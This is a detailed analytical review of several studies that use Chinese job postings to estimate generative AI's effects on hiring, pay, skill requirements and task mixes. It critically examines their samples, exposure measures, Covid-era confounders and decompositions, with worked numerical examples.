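The increase also makes the outcome hard to interpret. If the random sample follows the platform's total, Zhaopin carried more than three times as many advertisements per month after the release, so employers may not have wanted fewer people overall even if each advertisement sought fewer. An employer who replaced one advertisement for ten clerks with ten advertisements for one clerk each would appear to have cut demand by 90%.

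He and Li report that competition for exposed jobs also increased, but they measure it as applicants per opening. This ratio rises when an advertisement lists fewer openings, even if no more people apply.

### Sample, outcome or period

| | Liao, Guo and Zhao | He and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Postings | Over 550,000 | 7,339 |
| Employers | Listed firms | All kinds |
| Period | January 2022–March 2024 | January 2022–December 2023 |
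| Start of "after" | After the first quarter of 2023 | December 2022 |
| Measure of hiring | Occupation's share of postings | People sought per advertisement |
| Hiring in more exposed occupations | No clear change | Fell |
| Advertised pay, per standard deviation of exposure | +3.8% | +5.3% |

The results probably differ mainly because the two teams measured different outcomes. Both results could be true of the same firms, since an occupation can keep its share of postings while each posting seeks fewer people. The teams' estimates for pay, the one outcome both measured, are close. Their findings on experience are also consistent, because a loss of vacancies for beginners would raise the average experience requirement.

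The sample may also matter, because listed firms are larger than most employers and many are state-controlled. He and Li found no cut in routine jobs among state-owned firms. The difference in period is smaller, but it covers the unusual months when China reopened. December 2022 to March 2023 counts as "after" in one study and mostly as "before" in the other. Liao and colleagues could settle much of this by adding up the number of people sought in their postings, if their data include it.

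### Pay in Beijing

Advertised pay moved the other way in a study of Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 5 million job postings from 2018 to 2024 to compare 1,383 neighbourhoods rather than occupations. Five language models rated each occupation's exposure, and the researchers averaged these ratings over the jobs advertised in each neighbourhood in 2018. Exposure was highest around Zhongguancun (the technology district), Financial Street and the central business district.

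After 2022, a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed had advertised pay about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers call this a "high-skill trap" because the same neighbourhoods kept attracting highly educated workers. They suggest that generative AI may let less skilled people do work that used to need an expert, and that too many graduates may be competing for the expert work that remains.

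The Beijing result does not necessarily contradict the national ones. Liao and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, while average pay in a neighbourhood also depends on which jobs its employers advertise. If software companies in Zhongguancun advertise fewer engineering jobs and the same number of reception jobs, average pay there can fall even if engineers' pay rises.

It is less clear that generative AI caused the fall. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The government began tightening regulation of technology companies that year, and a property slump followed in 2022. He, Zhao and colleagues controlled for each neighbourhood's 2018 share of jobs in information technology, in property and construction, and in catering, hotels and transport. The estimate barely changed, which makes these other explanations less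 likely, though an industry's share of jobs only roughly measures how badly regulation hurt particular firms.

The researchers also tried an instrument that predicts each neighbourhood's exposure from its mix of industries in 2018. It failed the test for parallel trends, so neighbourhoods with industries that AI affects were already following a different trend before ChatGPT's release. This weakens the main result too, because a neighbourhood's exposure depends heavily on its industries. Neither of the two proposed explanations had statistically significant support in the difference-in-differences tests.

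### Applicants and entry-level jobs

A fall in vacancies for beginners should also affect applicants. Zhang Dandan and Li Qiang, a vice president of Zhaopin, studied applications on the platform in *How is AI reshaping the employment market* (2025). They report that 40–45% of applications were mismatched, because the applicant either had more education than the job required or had studied a field that had little to do with it. Mismatch also rose sharply among applicants who came close to being hired. Zhang and Li blame an expansion of higher education that outpaced the supply of graduate jobs.

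In highly exposed occupations, such as data analysis and content creation, mismatch eased after the release of ChatGPT, and fewer applicants were overqualified. Applications rose, and employers replied to a smaller share of them. Zhang and Li suggest that firms now describe jobs more precisely, set higher requirements and divide the work into more specialised roles. Advertisements for exposed jobs did name more tasks and skills than before.

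But higher requirements reduce this kind of mismatch by definition. If an employer starts asking for a master's degree instead of a bachelor's, an applicant with a master's is no longer overqualified, even if the work is the same and the applicant is no better off. The comparison also has a short baseline, because the applicant data begin only in 2021, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Is Quietly Fixing a Key Problem in China’s Labor Market* (2025).

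A study of another Chinese recruitment platform suggests that more unsuitable people are applying. Miaozhe Han of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and co-authors followed contacts between firms and candidates through to interviews. For jobs highly exposed to AI, candidates started more conversations but got fewer interviews from them, while firms started fewer conversations and got more interviews. Total interviews did not change. The researchers think generative AI makes it easier for people without the usual background to apply. Both studies found more applications and a lower success rate for each one, but this could also happen in any slump, because worried jobseekers apply more widely.

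Zhang thinks AI is slowing recruitment more than it is causing layoffs. In a June 2026 interview with Caixin, Zhang said that employment and unemployment rates had stayed stable across countries, and that firms were recruiting fewer people from outside without dismissing existing staff. Qu (2026) published the interview in Chinese as *AI暂未带来就业率变化，但年轻人就业更难了* ("AI has not yet changed employment rates, but young people find it harder to get work"). In the English account, Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang added that workers who lost their jobs usually found new ones quickly.

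The findings on experience support the claim about recruitment, and Li Shangyi also reports that recruitment in the most affected occupations fell between 2022 and 2024. Job postings cannot test the claim about layoffs, because a firm can dismiss workers without posting an ad. Zhang's team has extended its research to people already in work and people who have lost jobs, who are the right groups to study for this. Stable employment rates are weaker support, because they would also be expected if AI had no effect.

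### When generative AI reached China

ChatGPT's release date is a poor dividing line for China. A week later, on 7 December 2022, the government dropped most of its Covid testing and quarantine rules, and on 8 January 2023 it ended quarantine for arrivals from abroad. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so to use it, people there needed a foreign phone number and software that got around internet controls. Baidu presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, but only invited users could try it until it opened to the public on 31 August 2023.

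The end of zero-Covid probably makes the fall in hiring for AI-exposed occupations look larger than it was. Restaurants, hotels and shops could recruit normally again, and most of their jobs have low exposure to AI. A reopened hotel may seek twenty cleaners in one advertisement, which raises the number of people sought per advertisement in an unexposed occupation. Exposed occupations then appear to decline by comparison. In He and Li's data, zero-Covid covers every month before ChatGPT's release but only the first week of December after it. Their provincial controls cannot separate the effects of reopening from those of ChatGPT, because reopening affected some occupations more than others within the same province.

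Lockdowns would have the same effect on the comparison, since they did less harm to jobs that people can do from home, which are mostly the exposed ones. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of Britain, reports a correlation of 0.82 across occupations between exposure and suitability for home working. If the correlation is similar in China, only about a third of the variation in exposure is unrelated to home working. The wave of infections in December 2022 and January 2023 would have had the opposite effect, because it kept customers and staff away from face-to-face businesses, but it lasted only weeks.

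The likely bias is different for pay and requirements. If restaurants raised wages to win back staff, pay in exposed occupations would fall by comparison. The estimated decline in Beijing would then be too large, and the estimated increases in the two national studies too small. If employers in a hurry also accepted people with less schooling or experience, requirements in exposed occupations would seem to have risen even if they had not changed.

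Late access to chatbots should make the estimates too small. Suppose exposed hiring fell by 20%, but only once the public could use Ernie Bot. He and Li would then have four affected months out of thirteen and, with equal numbers of advertisements each month, would find an average fall of about 6%. Liao and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing a later starting date. But some firms may have reacted to ChatGPT before they could use it, or used it unofficially. If so, the "before" period would contain part of the effect, which would also make the estimate too small.

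Nobody knows the size of either bias, so the two cannot be assumed to cancel out. The timing gives some indication of which matters more. In Beijing the fall in pay was about 17.5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and only the first was statistically significant. Many more people used generative AI in 2024, so its effect should have grown. He, Zhao and colleagues think workers and firms were adapting, but the pattern also fits a temporary disturbance such as reopening.

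Both national teams say they checked for these problems, but neither published the estimates. He and Li controlled for the release of Ernie Bot and of two image generators. Liao and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of policy changes connected with "major events", which may mean Covid.

Reopening cannot fully explain the decline in AI-exposed occupations if it continued up to 2026, as it did in the 752.6 million postings that Chen, Fang and colleagues collected. But the decline may have started before ChatGPT, a problem that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises for the United States. A fairer test would follow occupations that people can do equally well from home, quarter by quarter from before the pandemic. Reopening should affect these occupations about equally, so if a gap between the more and less AI-exposed ones opened during 2023 and kept widening, that would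 be much better evidence of an effect from AI.

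## Skill mix in 67 million vacancies from firms of all sizes

Most Chinese employers are far smaller than listed firms. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* covers about 67 million job postings by 1.4 million firms of all sizes from 2019 to 2024. It compares the mix of skills a firm asks for with the firm's AI exposure, meaning how closely the tasks in its advertised jobs resemble recent AI patents.

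When a firm's routine tasks are more exposed, its postings mention equipment and other "routine manual" skills more often and all other skills less often. The differences are small, and they may mostly reflect which jobs the firm happened to advertise that year.

### Firms with eight postings a year

The postings come from the platforms 51job and Zhaopin. The researchers grouped them by firm and year into 3.62 million firm-years. They say the median firm posts eight jobs a year, though their summary statistics imply six or seven. A listed firm in the study by Chen, Sun and Yuan probably posted around 500.

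A small firm might advertise for two shop assistants and a driver one year and an accountant the next. The skills in its postings would change a great deal, even if its requirements for each job stayed the same.

The sample is also very urban. Nineteen large cities account for about 71% of the postings.

### From patents to exposure

The researchers took 10,160 task descriptions from the 2022 edition of China's occupational dictionary. A language model, GLM-4.7, classified 62% of them as routine, meaning that a worker can do them by following explicit rules, and the rest as nonroutine. The researchers then used a multilingual embedding model to compare each task with the titles and abstracts of Chinese AI patents. For each task and year, they kept the 50 most similar patents and counted only the similarity above a threshold:

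$$x_{i,t}=\sum_{k=1}^{50}\max(0,\ s_{ik}-\kappa_t)$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between task *i* and patent *k*, and κ is the threshold for year *t*. An occupation's displacement exposure is the sum of *x* over its routine tasks, and its augmentation exposure is the sum over its nonroutine tasks:

$$\text{Displacement}_{o,t}=\sum_{i\in R_o}x_{i,t}\qquad\text{Augmentation}_{o,t}=\sum_{i\in N_o}x_{i,t}$$

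The table works through an invented loan officer with three tasks, using three patents per task instead of 50 and a threshold of 0.70.

| Task | Type | Similarity to the closest patents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check applications for missing documents | Routine | 0.72, 0.71, 0.65 | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.030 |
| Record repayments | Routine | 0.706, 0.68, 0.66 | 0.006 |
| Judge a borrower's business plan | Nonroutine | 0.71, 0.69, 0.60 | 0.010 |

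Loan officers have a displacement exposure of 0.036 and an augmentation exposure of 0.010. A firm's exposure is the average over its postings. If a small lender posts eight jobs, two for loan officers and six with no exposure, its displacement exposure is 0.036 × 2/8 = 0.009. This is one standard deviation in the data, so two vacancies could move a typical small firm's exposure by that much.

The scores have some odd properties. The threshold for each year is the 60th percentile of the tasks' similarity to their closest patent, so 60% of tasks seem to score zero every year, however fast AI advances. Exposure rounds to zero in at least half of the firm-years. The scores are also sums, so an occupation can score higher just because the dictionary lists more tasks for it.

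### What the two labels assume

The method comes from *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), which covers American workers and important patents of every kind. In one example, a patent for processing medical savings accounts closely matches the routine tasks of insurance claims clerks, so it counts as labor-saving. A patent for estimating construction costs matches the nonroutine tasks of architects, so it counts as labor-augmenting. A method for copying DNA counts as both, because it is labor-augmenting for biochemists and labor-saving for laboratory technicians.

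Kogan and colleagues tested the assumption behind these labels. They grouped workers by occupation and industry, then compared groups at the median and the 90th percentile of exposure. A group's total pay fell by 4.6% over the next decade with higher labor-saving exposure and rose by 9.1% with higher labor-augmenting exposure. The rise came mainly from extra jobs, but workers already in the occupation earned slightly less, especially if they were older or highly paid.

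The Chinese study has no such test, and the assumption is less likely to hold for recent AI. A law firm might use a language model that drafts contracts to replace junior lawyers, but this method would count a patent for that model as augmentation because drafting contracts is nonroutine work. "Displacement" and "augmentation" are therefore best read as measures of how similar AI patents are to routine and nonroutine tasks, not of AI's effect on jobs.

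### Estimates for four groups of skills

To measure skill demand, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read each job description and mark which of O*NET's 35 general skills it mentioned. The model agreed fairly well with people who coded 500 postings by hand (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.70). The researchers sorted the skills into four groups and calculated each group's share of all the skill mentions in a firm's postings that year. They then estimated:

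$$Y_{ft}=\beta_D D_{ft}+\beta_A A_{ft}+\theta\ln(\text{postings}_{ft})+a_f+c_{gt}+u_{ft}$$

*Y* is the share of one skill group, and *D* and *A* are the firm's displacement and augmentation exposure, which the researchers describe as lagged by a year. The terms *a* and *c* are fixed effects, *a* for each firm and *c* for each city *g* in each year. The table shows the results as changes per 1,000 skill mentions when exposure is one standard deviation higher.

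| Skill group | Examples | Average share (%) | Displacement | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytical | Critical thinking, programming | 18.7 | −4 | +0.4 |
| Nonroutine social | Negotiation, persuasion | 44.7 | −3 | −1.9 |
| Routine cognitive | Writing, mathematics | 28.3 | −3 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Routine manual | Repairing, quality control | 8.3 | +10 | +1.7 |

The researchers describe the displacement results as about 10 more routine-manual roles per 1,000 postings, 4 fewer nonroutine-analytical roles, and 3 fewer in each of the other two groups. This description is imprecise because the shares count mentions of skills, and one advertisement can mention skills from all four groups. Even if the shares did count roles, the increase at a firm with eight postings would be less than a tenth of a routine-manual job.

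Splitting AI exposure into displacement and augmentation changes the results most for analytical skills. With a single measure of total exposure, the coefficient is −0.072, so greater AI exposure seems to be associated with lower demand for these skills. With the split, the coefficient is −0.380 for displacement and +0.033 for augmentation. The coefficient for total exposure is roughly an average of these two, weighted by how much each kind of exposure varies, so the positive association with augmentation isn't visible in it.

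The positive link is tiny, though, at 0.4 mentions per 1,000, or about 0.2% of the analytical share. With 3.5 million observations, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

The large rise in demand for routine manual skills is harder to explain, because demand should fall if AI displaces routine work. The researchers suggest that algorithms cannot easily replace work that requires someone to be physically present. But their routine manual group also includes time management and the management of budgets and materials, which are not manual skills. Separate results for the nine skills would show whether firms wanted more repairers or more people who could manage budgets.

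### De-coring

The researchers' main idea is "de-coring". A firm with a strong core wants a few skills that matter a great deal to the job. A de-cored firm asks for a wider spread of skills, and none of them matters as much. The researchers use the word for three changes that go with AI exposure:

- The skills a firm mentions have lower average importance, according to O*NET's ratings.
- The firm's mentions are more evenly spread over different skills.
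- Within a group of skills, share and importance can move in opposite directions.

The measure of spread is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each skill in a firm's mentions. A firm that divides its mentions equally between two skills scores 0.5, and one that divides them equally among ten scores 0.9.

Importance fell slightly with both kinds of exposure. A one-standard-deviation increase in displacement exposure was associated with a fall of about 0.006 points on a five-point scale, and the same increase in augmentation exposure with a fall of about 0.002 points. Spread rose only with augmentation exposure, by about 0.001 from an average of 0.83.

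The changes within each group were mixed:

| Skill group | Displacement: share | Displacement: importance | Augmentation: share | Augmentation: importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytical | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Nonroutine social | Falls | Falls | Falls | No clear change |
| Routine cognitive | Falls | Rises | No clear change | Rises |
| Routine manual | Rises | Falls | Rises | Falls |

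Share and importance often diverge. Under displacement, importance rose in two of the four groups, whereas a general loss of depth would lower it in all of them.

De-coring was concentrated in small firms and in firms with low entry requirements. The researchers split firms at the median by size, pay, and required education and experience. In each split, the fall in skill importance associated with displacement exposure was smaller in the upper half, and the difference was largest for firm size. They conclude that training should give workers a broad range of skills instead of deeper specialisation, especially at small firms, which have the fewest resources for retraining.

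When a firm's displacement exposure was one standard deviation higher, it also asked for about 0.1 fewer years of education and eight fewer days of experience, and offered 1.9% lower pay. Higher augmentation exposure was associated with slightly lower experience requirements and pay, but had no clear association with education requirements. At listed firms, by contrast, requirements and pay rose in exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT. But that comparison was within occupations, while the figures here are averages across all the jobs a firm advertised.

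### American ratings and Chinese depth

The researchers treat O*NET's importance rating as a measure of how deeply an employer needs a skill. But O*NET rates importance from 1 to 5 and uses a separate "level" scale, from 0 to 7, for how much of the skill a job needs, according to O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, for example, but lawyers need a higher level of it.

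Eight trained analysts, not employers, rate the skills for each American occupation, according to _O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills_ (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2024). They agree closely with one another, but they rate the occupation in general rather than any particular vacancy.

The Chinese study also seems to give each skill a single rating, averaged over all occupations. O*NET's ratings for individual occupations include 1.00 for installation among compliance officers and 4.25 for writing among regulatory affairs managers. Firm averages in the Chinese data stay between 1.244 and 3.597, as they would if each skill had a single rating. In that case, "expert negotiator" and "some negotiation experience" count the same, and a firm's score can change only when the firm mentions different skills.

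Fixed averages would also understate the depth of manual skills. In the latest round of ratings that Burgoyne and Reeder report, at least six of the eight analysts gave installation the lowest possible importance in 86 of 101 occupations. Its average is low because few occupations involve installing anything, but a firm that advertises for someone to install lifts needs that skill badly.

Multiplying the displacement estimate for each skill group's share by the group's average importance rating, and adding the results, gives a coefficient of −0.67, compared with the published −0.706. About 95% of the fall in importance therefore comes from firms mentioning more routine manual skills, which have an average rating of only 2.1. This part of the fall would disappear if Chinese employers rated those skills at about 2.7.

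Some evidence suggests that American ratings suit China. Taylor, Li and colleagues (2008), in *The Transportability of Job Information Across Countries*, gave O*NET questionnaires to about 1,000 supervisors, office clerks and programmers in China, Hong Kong and New Zealand. The workers ranked the importance of skills and activities much as Americans in similar jobs did. But none of these jobs is mainly manual, and the manual ratings matter most here.

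Other evidence is less favourable. In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) used surveys of workers in 53 countries, including two surveys of Chinese cities, and found that differences in tasks within the same occupations explained 78% of the variation between countries in average AI exposure. Their figures imply that Chinese urban workers are about two thirds of a US standard deviation less exposed than American workers, partly because they are less likely to use computers.

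Ratings based on Chinese jobs would be better. Yicai Global's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* describes a Chinese counterpart to O*NET that draws on 743 million recruitment records. Even so, how often employers mention a skill does not measure how much of it they need.

### Exposure and the firm's own job mix

A firm's exposure and its mix of skills both depend on which jobs it advertises. Suppose a furniture shop posts eight sales jobs one year, then opens a workshop and posts four sales jobs and four machine operator jobs the next. If operators' routine tasks resemble patents for machine vision, the shop's displacement exposure rises. Its routine manual share also rises, because advertisements for operators mention equipment. Education and pay may fall. These changes match the main results even though the shop has not used any AI.

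The researchers argue that their two measures are not mechanically linked, because exposure comes from job titles and skills come from job descriptions. But both describe the same job in the same advertisement.

Using the previous year's exposure would weaken this link. The researchers' equation appears to do this, but they probably lagged only the patents and used the same year's jobs for both measures. A firm has no postings from the previous year in its first year in the data, so lagging its exposure would remove at least one observation for each of the 1.4 million firms. That would leave at most about 2.2 million observations, but the main regression for total exposure has 3.61 million.

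Their own theory separates the two ways a firm's skill mix can change:

$$\Delta w_k\approx\sum_j\phi_{jk}\,\Delta\pi_j+\sum_j\pi_j\,\Delta\phi_{jk}$$

Here *w* is the share of skill group *k* at the firm, π is job *j*'s share of the firm's postings, and φ is the weight of the skill group within that job. The Δπ term measures the change in which jobs the firm advertises, and the Δφ term measures the change in what each job requires. The researchers acknowledge that their skill shares combine both changes. The furniture shop changed only which jobs it advertised (Δπ). De-coring as a threat to workers' expertise would have to appear as a change in what each job requires (Δφ).

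The results are concentrated in small firms, which also fits this explanation. A firm with hundreds of postings has a fairly stable mix of jobs, so more of the change in its exposure comes from new patents. If the results came mainly from the job mix, they would be weaker at such firms, and the researchers found that they were.

However, in one check that controlled for the education, experience and pay in a firm's postings, the fall in average importance became slightly larger, but the changes within skill groups under displacement shrank by 9–24%. These controls only partly capture the job mix, because a machine operator and a shop assistant may need the same schooling and earn the same pay.

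A better test would fix each firm's job mix in its first year and let only the patents change. The researchers could also compare the same occupation across industries, as Kogan and colleagues did, or include fixed effects for each occupation within each firm.

Matching job titles adds more noise. The postings contain 16.3 million job titles, and the researchers tried to match only the 200,000 most common ones after tidying them. They matched about half of these, and the matched titles cover 46% of the postings. The exposure of a firm with eight postings may therefore be based on only three or four of them. The researchers think the matched jobs are more standardised and more often at larger firms, but they publish no comparison with the unmatched jobs.

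### The test for omitted influences

The researchers claim only correlation. They also apply a test by the economist Emily Oster, which calculates how strong an unobserved influence would have to be, relative to the observed controls, to reduce an estimate to zero. This relative strength is called δ, and by convention a result passes if δ is above 1 or below −1.

Nearly all the results pass the test, many with δ above 100. But the test's only control variable is the number of postings, which explains very little of most of these outcomes. A large δ means that an unobserved influence would have to matter far more than the number of postings to overturn the result, and the kind of job a firm advertises could easily matter that much.

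Only the link between augmentation exposure and a wider spread of skills fails, with a δ of 0.4. This is a real weakness, because a firm that places more postings will mention more skills, and the estimate is reliable only if the regression removes that effect completely. The researchers do not see it as a weakness and attribute the low δ to the number of postings, which explains spread unusually well. Without this result, de-coring loses one of its three parts.

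The pandemic also changed what firms asked for in these years. *Economic Downturns, Skill Upgrading, and Export-Led Resilience* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 122 million Chinese postings and finds that where people's movement fell more, employers posted fewer vacancies and asked for more education and experience. City-by-year fixed effects remove the effects of a lockdown that were common to all firms in a city, but not differences in how it affected, say, a restaurant and a software company. The researchers found much the same results when they excluded 2020, but their data still included the 2022 lockdowns.

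## Requirements and tasks in 750 million Chinese job advertisements

Chen, Fang and colleagues used 752.6 million postings from January 2022 to June 2026 to measure changes in which jobs firms advertise separately from changes in what each job involves. The study of 67 million postings could not separate the two. They found that advertised work has shifted away from tasks exposed to language models since late 2023, mainly because exposed jobs make up a smaller share of postings, not because employers have removed exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. The results do not show whether AI caused this shift.

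### Two lists in employers' own words

The researchers built separate lists of requirements and tasks from employers' wording in four steps:

1. A language model read 2.31 million job descriptions, at most 100 for each combination of occupation, platform and year. It broke them into short phrases that each named one ability, credential, condition or action. This gave 2.9 million different requirement phrases and 7.3 million different task phrases.
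2. The researchers grouped similar phrases using embeddings, and a language model judged about 520,000 pairs of neighbouring groups. They merged a pair if the model decided that both named the same thing, or nearly the same thing. "Maintain client relationships" took in 797 wordings, while "equipment maintenance" and "client maintenance" stayed apart.
3. Five language models wrote search patterns for each item. The researchers kept whichever set best reproduced the counts from the first step.
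4. A computer searched all 116 million different descriptions for these patterns, and every copy of a description inherited its matches.

The finished lists contain 20,721 requirements and 44,479 tasks. An average posting mentions 16 items, about half of them tasks. The researchers classified each task by business area (32 in total) and kind of action (26), so maintaining equipment and maintaining client relationships are in different categories.

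The researchers used language models only on the sample and the lists, which kept the cost of the 520,000 judgments to about 3,300 yuan. A full search takes only hours on one workstation, so they can apply the same patterns to every year whenever they revise the lists.

Merging can combine groups that are quite different, because if the model matches A with B and B with C, all three become one item. Checks on single pairs would not reveal this. The item "Maintain client relationships" combines eighteen of the original groups.

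The patterns reproduce the first model's output fairly well. On descriptions set aside for testing, the two sets of task counts had a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. But this compares two automated methods, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy against human judgment.

### Scoring exposure

GPT-5.5 then gave each item a score from 0 to 1 for how far current language models could speed up or take over its main output. Greeting walk-in customers scored 0.20 and analysing data scored 0.75. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the items its postings mention. Unlike a score built on O*NET, it can differ between months, cities and pay levels. The item scores stay fixed, so a change in average exposure comes from the advertisements, not from progress in AI.

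The researchers chose GPT-5.5 after testing fourteen models on 100 items. The test measured agreement among models, because its benchmark was the consensus of the same fourteen. A comparison with leading American exposure measures is a more useful check, and the occupation averages correlate with those measures at 0.73 to 0.79.

A high exposure score does not mean that AI can replace the worker. Handling customer complaints, for example, scores high on both exposure and the need for human judgment and trust. Exposure also tends to be lower for routine tasks, with a correlation of −0.35 between exposure and how closely the work follows fixed steps. This is another reason to doubt the assumption in *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* that AI's similarity to routine tasks measures displacement.

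### Accountants and Java developers

An accountant at a small trading company may record receipts and close the books each month, while one at a listed company may plan its taxes and prepare reports for regulators. Chen, Fang and colleagues looked for such differences in accountant postings from January 2025 to April 2026. Bookkeeping and tax work made up 68% of task mentions in postings that offered less than 5,000 yuan a month and 49% in those that offered 30,000–50,000 yuan. Compliance, data analysis and administration made up a larger share in the better-paid postings.

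The certificates that employers ask for change too. The table gives the percentage of accountant postings that require each one.

| Certificate | Under 5,000 yuan | 5,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 | 12,000–20,000 | 20,000–30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any certificate | 28.0 | 39.6 | 46.5 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| Junior accountant | 12.5 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Intermediate accountant | 1.9 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 9.2 |
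| Certified public accountant | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Tax accountant | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Chen, Fang and colleagues call this a staircase, with the junior certificate at the bottom and the intermediate one at the top. The pattern is less clear in the highest band, where all four certificates become less common but half the postings still ask for some kind of certificate. The four rates add up to 21.9%, so at least 29.6% of these postings must ask only for something else, perhaps another licence or an unnamed "professional qualification". The corresponding minimum in the lowest band is 10.9%.

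Licences and certificates made up 7.2% of all requirement mentions in the lowest-paid postings and 8.5% in the highest-paid, because lists of requirements get longer as pay rises. From the lowest-paid postings to the highest-paid, character traits such as carefulness fell from 22.4% of mentions to 14.2%, while experience rose from 8.8% to 15.2%. The researchers suggest this is because employers stop asking candidates to vouch for their own character when they can ask for something they can check. A study that used broad skill groups would have missed most of these differences.

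Java developers have much the same tasks at every level of experience, and only 3–5% of their job postings require a certificate. Accountants' tasks and requirements both vary about three times as much, by a standard measure of how far two mixes differ. However, the researchers grouped accountants by pay and Java developers by experience, which may explain some of the contrast.

Exposure varies most among production workers. Their average score rises from below 0.2 in the lowest-paid postings to about 0.48 in the best-paid ones, which describe quality records and coordination more than assembly. Accountants' average exposure changes relatively little with pay, so the tasks that replace bookkeeping in better-paid postings must be about as exposed as bookkeeping.

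### Exposed occupations and exposed tasks

Chen, Fang and colleagues compared postings on the two largest platforms in the last quarter of 2023 with those in January–April 2026. For the 962 occupations with at least 1,000 postings in each period, they related the change in the logarithm of each occupation's share of postings to its initial exposure. The slope was −1.33, which means that if one occupation's initial exposure score was 0.1 higher than another's, its share typically fell by about 12% relative to the other's.

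They did the same for 697 cells of the task grid, using each cell's share of task mentions. The slope was −0.83, or about 8% for a difference of 0.1. Each cell is a broad category of tasks, so its share can stay the same while individual tasks within it appear or disappear.

Exposure accounts for only about 6% of the variation between occupations, so an occupation's score is a poor guide to what happened to it. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly −2.2 to −0.4 for occupations and −1.3 to −0.3 for tasks, so it is less certain that the slopes differ than that both are negative. The published figures give large occupations more weight but treat all task cells equally. The occupation slope is still steeper than the task slope when both are weighted (−1.33 and −0.59) and when neither is (−2.94 and −0.83).

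On the three platforms with the steadiest coverage, the average exposure of everything employers mentioned, including requirements, fell by 0.012, or about 3%, between late 2023 and April 2026. It would have risen by 0.012 if each occupation had kept its 2023 share of mentions.

A hypothetical labour market with two occupations shows how all this can be true at once. In it, text tasks have an exposure of 0.7 and hands-on tasks 0.1, and every posting mentions the same number of tasks.

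| | Before | After | After, with the old mix of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' share of postings | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Warehouse keepers' share of postings | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Text tasks in a clerk's posting | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Text tasks in a warehouse keeper's posting | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Text tasks in all postings | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| Average exposure | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.412 |

Both jobs involve slightly more text work than before, but average exposure falls by 0.012 because clerks make up a smaller share of the total. If the mix of jobs had not changed, average exposure would have risen by 0.012.

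Clerks' share of postings falls by a fifth, while text tasks' share of mentions falls by only 4%. Even if neither job had changed, text tasks' share would have fallen by only 8%, from 50% to 46%, because warehouse keepers also do some text work.

Exposed tasks therefore decline more slowly than exposed occupations largely because of arithmetic, as Chen, Fang and colleagues accept. Some of the work was in the growing occupation from the start, so it need not have moved from clerks to other people, although the researchers' statement that "the tasks outlive the jobs that carried them" could suggest that it did.

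### Fewer postings or different content

The researchers' main decomposition separates the two channels exactly:

$$\Delta s_c=\sum_o\Delta w_o\,\bar m_{oc}+\sum_o\bar w_o\,\Delta m_{oc}$$

Here *s* is task cell *c*'s share of all task mentions, *w* is occupation *o*'s share of all task mentions, and *m* is the share of that occupation's mentions that falls in the cell. A bar marks the average of the two periods. The first term measures the change in the mix of occupations, and the second measures the change in the mix of tasks within each occupation.

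For text tasks in the example, the first term is (−0.1 × 0.71) + (0.1 × 0.31) = −0.04. The second is (0.45 × 0.02) + (0.55 × 0.02) = +0.02. They sum to −0.02, the fall of 2 percentage points.

On the largest platform, the mix of occupations accounts for nearly all of the link between exposure and decline, with a slope of −0.74 compared with −0.01 for changes within occupations. A second decomposition adds the number of tasks that each posting mentions, which has a slope of +0.05. The decline in exposed tasks therefore did not result from advertisements for exposed jobs listing fewer tasks.

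Average exposure rose by 0.012 with the mix of occupations held fixed, yet the slope within occupations is almost zero. These results can differ because the average includes requirements and gives common items more weight, while the decomposition covers only tasks and counts every cell equally. Employers may have started to ask for more exposed skills, such as data analysis, while the tasks they listed hardly changed.

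The decomposition also cannot detect changes inside a cell. An employer who replaces "write product descriptions" with "write product descriptions with AI tools" has changed the work, but both phrases probably belong to the same cell.

### Studies that hold occupation constant

Chen, Sun and Yuan look for new skills within occupations. If listed firms have behaved like the employers in this larger dataset, this approach would miss most of the recent change. When a firm stops advertising for translators, its translator postings drop out of that year's data instead of counting as zero. A small effect within occupations is therefore weak evidence that AI has had little effect on recruitment.

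The comparison is limited because the listed-firm postings end in 2022, while the decomposition starts in late 2023 and covers employers of every kind. Listed firms may find it easier than small ones to redesign a job.

Even within an occupation, the mix of jobs a firm advertises can change. A firm's accountant postings may list harder certificates only because the firm no longer advertises the junior job. Comparing postings within the same occupation and pay band would remove some of this effect.

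The same problem affects exposure scores. A study that gives all production workers one score will probably understate the exposure of well-paid production jobs. If listed firms offer more of those jobs than other employers, the error will be largest for listed firms, which researchers study most.

### Coverage, scores and the business cycle

As in the study by Liao and colleagues, shares do not show whether the number of advertisements rose or fell. Growing platform coverage can also distort shares, so Chen, Fang and colleagues compare them on platforms with steady coverage, but they accept that the mix of employers within a platform could still change. If a platform signs up many factories, office jobs lose share even if office employers advertise as much as before.

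Errors in the exposure scores could also affect the slopes. Correcting for random error changes the task slope only from −0.83 to −0.86. That correction relies on disagreement between models, so it cannot account for mistakes they all share, such as overrating what AI can do in a real office.

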